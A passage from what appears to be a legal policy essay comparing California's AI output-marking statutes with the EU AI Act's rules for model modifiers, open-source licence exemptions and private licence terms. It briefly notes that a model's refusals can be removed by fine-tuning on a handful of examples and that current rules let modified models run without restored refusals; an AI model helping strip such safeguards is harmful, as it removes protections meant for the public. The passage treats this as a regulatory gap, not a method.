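| Who must mark output | Producers of systems with over a million monthly users | Producers of any system publicly accessible in California |
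| What the provider owes when it grants a licence | A contract term requiring licensees to keep the marking ability | A notice telling licensees about their legal duties |
| What the provider must do on learning of a breach | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | End the licence or send a notice within 72 hours |
| What the licensee must do | Stop using the system once the provider revokes the licence | After a notice, repair the system or stop, and report back within 96 hours |
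| If the licensee ignores this | Injunction and legal costs | Provider reports it to the Attorney General; the general $5,000 penalty seems to apply |

A developer whose licence is irrevocable can now comply by sending the licensee a notice. The licensee must then either make the system compliant or stop both using it and making it available, including any copies or modified versions. None of the model licences contained a restoration duty like this. It falls on the licensee who made the system non-compliant, provided the developer can identify them.

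Ending the licence may now be a weaker option than sending a notice. The old Act required licensees to stop after revocation, but under SB 1000 only people who receive a notice must repair or stop. A developer that only ends the licence would have to rely on copyright or contract to make the licensee stop, unless the licensee also owes the marking duty directly. A developer that doubts its rights in the weights should therefore send the notice.

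Either way, the developer has to act only if it knows about the breach, and the law expressly exempts it from monitoring or investigating licensees. That is reasonable for a small developer, but it lets a company avoid having to act by not checking for breaches.

No enforcement action seems to have become public by early December 2026. The original version was in force for less than two months, and SB 1000 also ends any suit filed under that version over conduct that is now lawful.

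### Small developers and model hubs

Removing the threshold probably matters more than the changes to the licence rule. *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now*, a blog post about the August draft, argues that anyone who publishes a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion that a person in Sacramento can download must meet every duty in the Act. The law covers anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a system, which plausibly includes a fine-tuner, though it is less clear that it includes someone who only compresses a model. Small developers can, however, direct users to another organisation's tool for checking the marks instead of building their own.

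The law requires a mark to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". Nobody can guarantee that for open weights, since a user can delete the code that adds the mark or train the model to stop adding it. According to the blog post, either the exception for what is not "technically feasible" removes the requirement for open weights, or publishing them in California becomes illegal. The first outcome seems more likely, because the exception now qualifies the whole marking duty.

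A developer would still have to publish a model that adds the mark by default, even if users can remove it.

From 1 January 2027, AB 853 prohibits model hubs, sites that offer model weights for download, from knowingly making available a system that does not add the required marks. SB 1000 left this rule in place, and a companion law signed the same day changed only the duties of large social media, messaging and search platforms, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026). Because the threshold no longer applies, the rule also covers models from small developers. A hub can remove a model that does not add the marks without relying on a licence, copyright or a complaint from the developer.

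How much this achieves depends on the word "knowingly". A weights file often doesn't show whether the system adds marks, because separate code may add them. The blog post predicts that hubs will respond with automatic filters, blocks on Californian users or a requirement that uploaders certify their models. Certification would at least make hobbyists aware of the law before they publish.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in Europe

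The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Someone who modifies another developer's model can also become a provider, and the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain when.

The Commission's test is whether the modifier used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, they use a third of the Commission's general threshold, which is 10²³ arithmetic operations for a general-purpose model and 10²⁵ for one the Act presumes to pose "systemic risk". The Commission calls the test indicative and can revise it.

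Almost no fine-tuner uses enough compute to come near the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, or word fragment. A model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would have needed about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold for modifying it would be a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. A hobbyist who fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of role-play would use about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is 1/500,000 of the threshold. The Act also applies only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so many hobbyists would fall outside it.

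Computing power is a poor measure of how much safety a modification removes. A person can remove a model's refusals with a handful of training examples, while a company that uses a third of the original computing power to teach a model Finnish may leave its refusals intact. The computing threshold makes more sense for the Act's documentation duties, since a modifier who has done little training has little to document. Even a modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification. The main exception is a model with systemic risk, whose new provider must test it and reduce serious risks. That could require stronger refusals, but few people can afford to modify a model on that scale.

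### Use restrictions and the open-source exemption

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, documentation and information for downstream companies, unless the model poses systemic risk. The exemption applies only if the licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model and the provider publishes the weights.

The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or restrict companies with more than a certain number of users. This rules out the FLUX non-commercial licence and Llama licences that require very large companies to ask Meta for permission. But the guidelines allow proportionate and non-discriminatory safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

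This is less strict than the Open Source Initiative's definition. A licence that bans only a short list of dangerous uses would probably qualify for the exemption. OpenRAIL-M is harder to judge, because some of its thirteen bans, such as the one on medical advice, also cover useful and fairly safe applications. A developer that wanted certainty would choose Apache 2.0, so the rule gives permissive licences an advantage. The advantage is small because exempt providers still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary.

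A preservation duty might be harder to justify under the guidelines than a use ban, because the guidelines allow limits on use. That allowance fits a filter duty like the one for FLUX better than a clause like NVIDIA's.

### Whom each law catches in the example chain

California's marking duty would not apply to the hobbyist's chat model, because it produces only text. The table therefore uses a hypothetical image generator for California and keeps the chat model for the EU.

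| Person | California, with an image generator | EU, with the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Must mark output, notify licensees and act on known breaches | Has a provider's duties if the model is general-purpose |
| Hobbyist | Probably owes the marking duty directly; must repair or stop after a notice | Not a provider, because the fine-tuning is too small |
| Person who compresses the model | Unclear whether compression "produces" a system | Not a provider |
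| Company | Owes the marking duty directly if it offers the application to the public | Must tell customers they are dealing with AI and mark generated text |
| Model hub | Must not knowingly offer the unmarked model from January 2027 | No comparable duty under the AI Act |

The two statutes change the company's position most. Under contract law it could run the model freely because it had never seen a licence, but under either statute a blank licence field is no defence. The EU's marking rule applies to whoever provides the finished AI system. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the chairs of the European group working on that rule, who described the European rules as aligned with California's.

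Under the rules in the table, the hobbyist could publish the chat model and the company could run it without restoring its damaged refusals.

### Working through the licence or around it

Breach of a direct duty is also easier to prove. To use California's original licence rule against a modifier, the state had to show that a licence existed, that the provider had revoked it and that the licensee had kept using the model. To enforce the marking duty, an official can generate an image and look for the mark, without tracing which models the modified one was built from. The EU's test for modifiers is harder for outsiders to apply, because only the modifier may know how much computing power they used.

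The sanctions don't depend on copyright or on a developer's losses. California can seek $5,000 a day from a covered provider, and the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These amounts would worry a company, but a government may have as much trouble as a developer in finding an anonymous hobbyist abroad.

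The licence is still useful for telling people about their duties, because a hobbyist is more likely to read a model's page than the California Business and Professions Code. SB 1000 uses licensing this way, requiring providers to notify licensees of duties that the statute itself creates. If the notice gets lost further down the chain, people there may not know about those duties but are still bound by them.

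Henderson and Lemley prefer statutes to private terms, and not only because of enforceability. They also worry that developers' restrictions discourage good-faith research and limit competition. They want legislatures to decide which uses of AI are good and which are bad, and to restrict the bad ones. This argument supports laws against harmful uses, such as those San Francisco relied on against the fake-nude websites, but it does not settle whether the law should also regulate modifications that make harm easier.

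As an intermediate option, a government agency could review and approve model licences before developers release the weights, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration suggested in 2024. Such an agency could require licences to include a preservation duty, but its approval would not create a copyright or bind someone who never saw the licence.

Private terms have a clear advantage in speed. Black Forest Labs could add its filter duty when it released a new model, whereas California took almost two years to bring its Act into force and then rewrote it within two months. But a company can drop a duty just as quickly, as NVIDIA did with its guardrail clause.

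Licences also seem to cross borders more easily than laws, since a developer can offer the same terms everywhere. Enforcing those terms would still require a court with jurisdiction over the person who broke them. California's law already covers foreign systems that people in the state can use, and it can also affect models whose makers it can't reach, through the hubs that host them.

The case for private terms is stronger on detail, because a developer can write a duty for one model while a legislature has to write for thousands. SB 1000's author told the Assembly committee that the 2024 Act no longer described the leading marking technologies accurately. WITNESS found a similar problem with marks that are tied to a file's exact contents, since even cropping an image breaks them. It asked the legislature to require a new mark that links back to the original.

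Chae and colleagues see a further role for private terms because the main laws on AI safety disclosures apply mostly to models trained with very large computing power. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and California's, in a separate law on frontier models, is 10²⁶. Most models that hobbyists modify are far smaller, so a licence may be the only document that mentions their safeguards.

A legislature could close that gap by extending California's notice-and-repair rule to refusals. It would have to settle how to measure a loss of refusals, which takes hundreds of requests and an agreed way to judge the answers. Marking mostly avoids this problem because one image can show that a mark is missing. The legislature would also have to decide whether someone who weakened a model by accident should pay a penalty or just get time to repair it.
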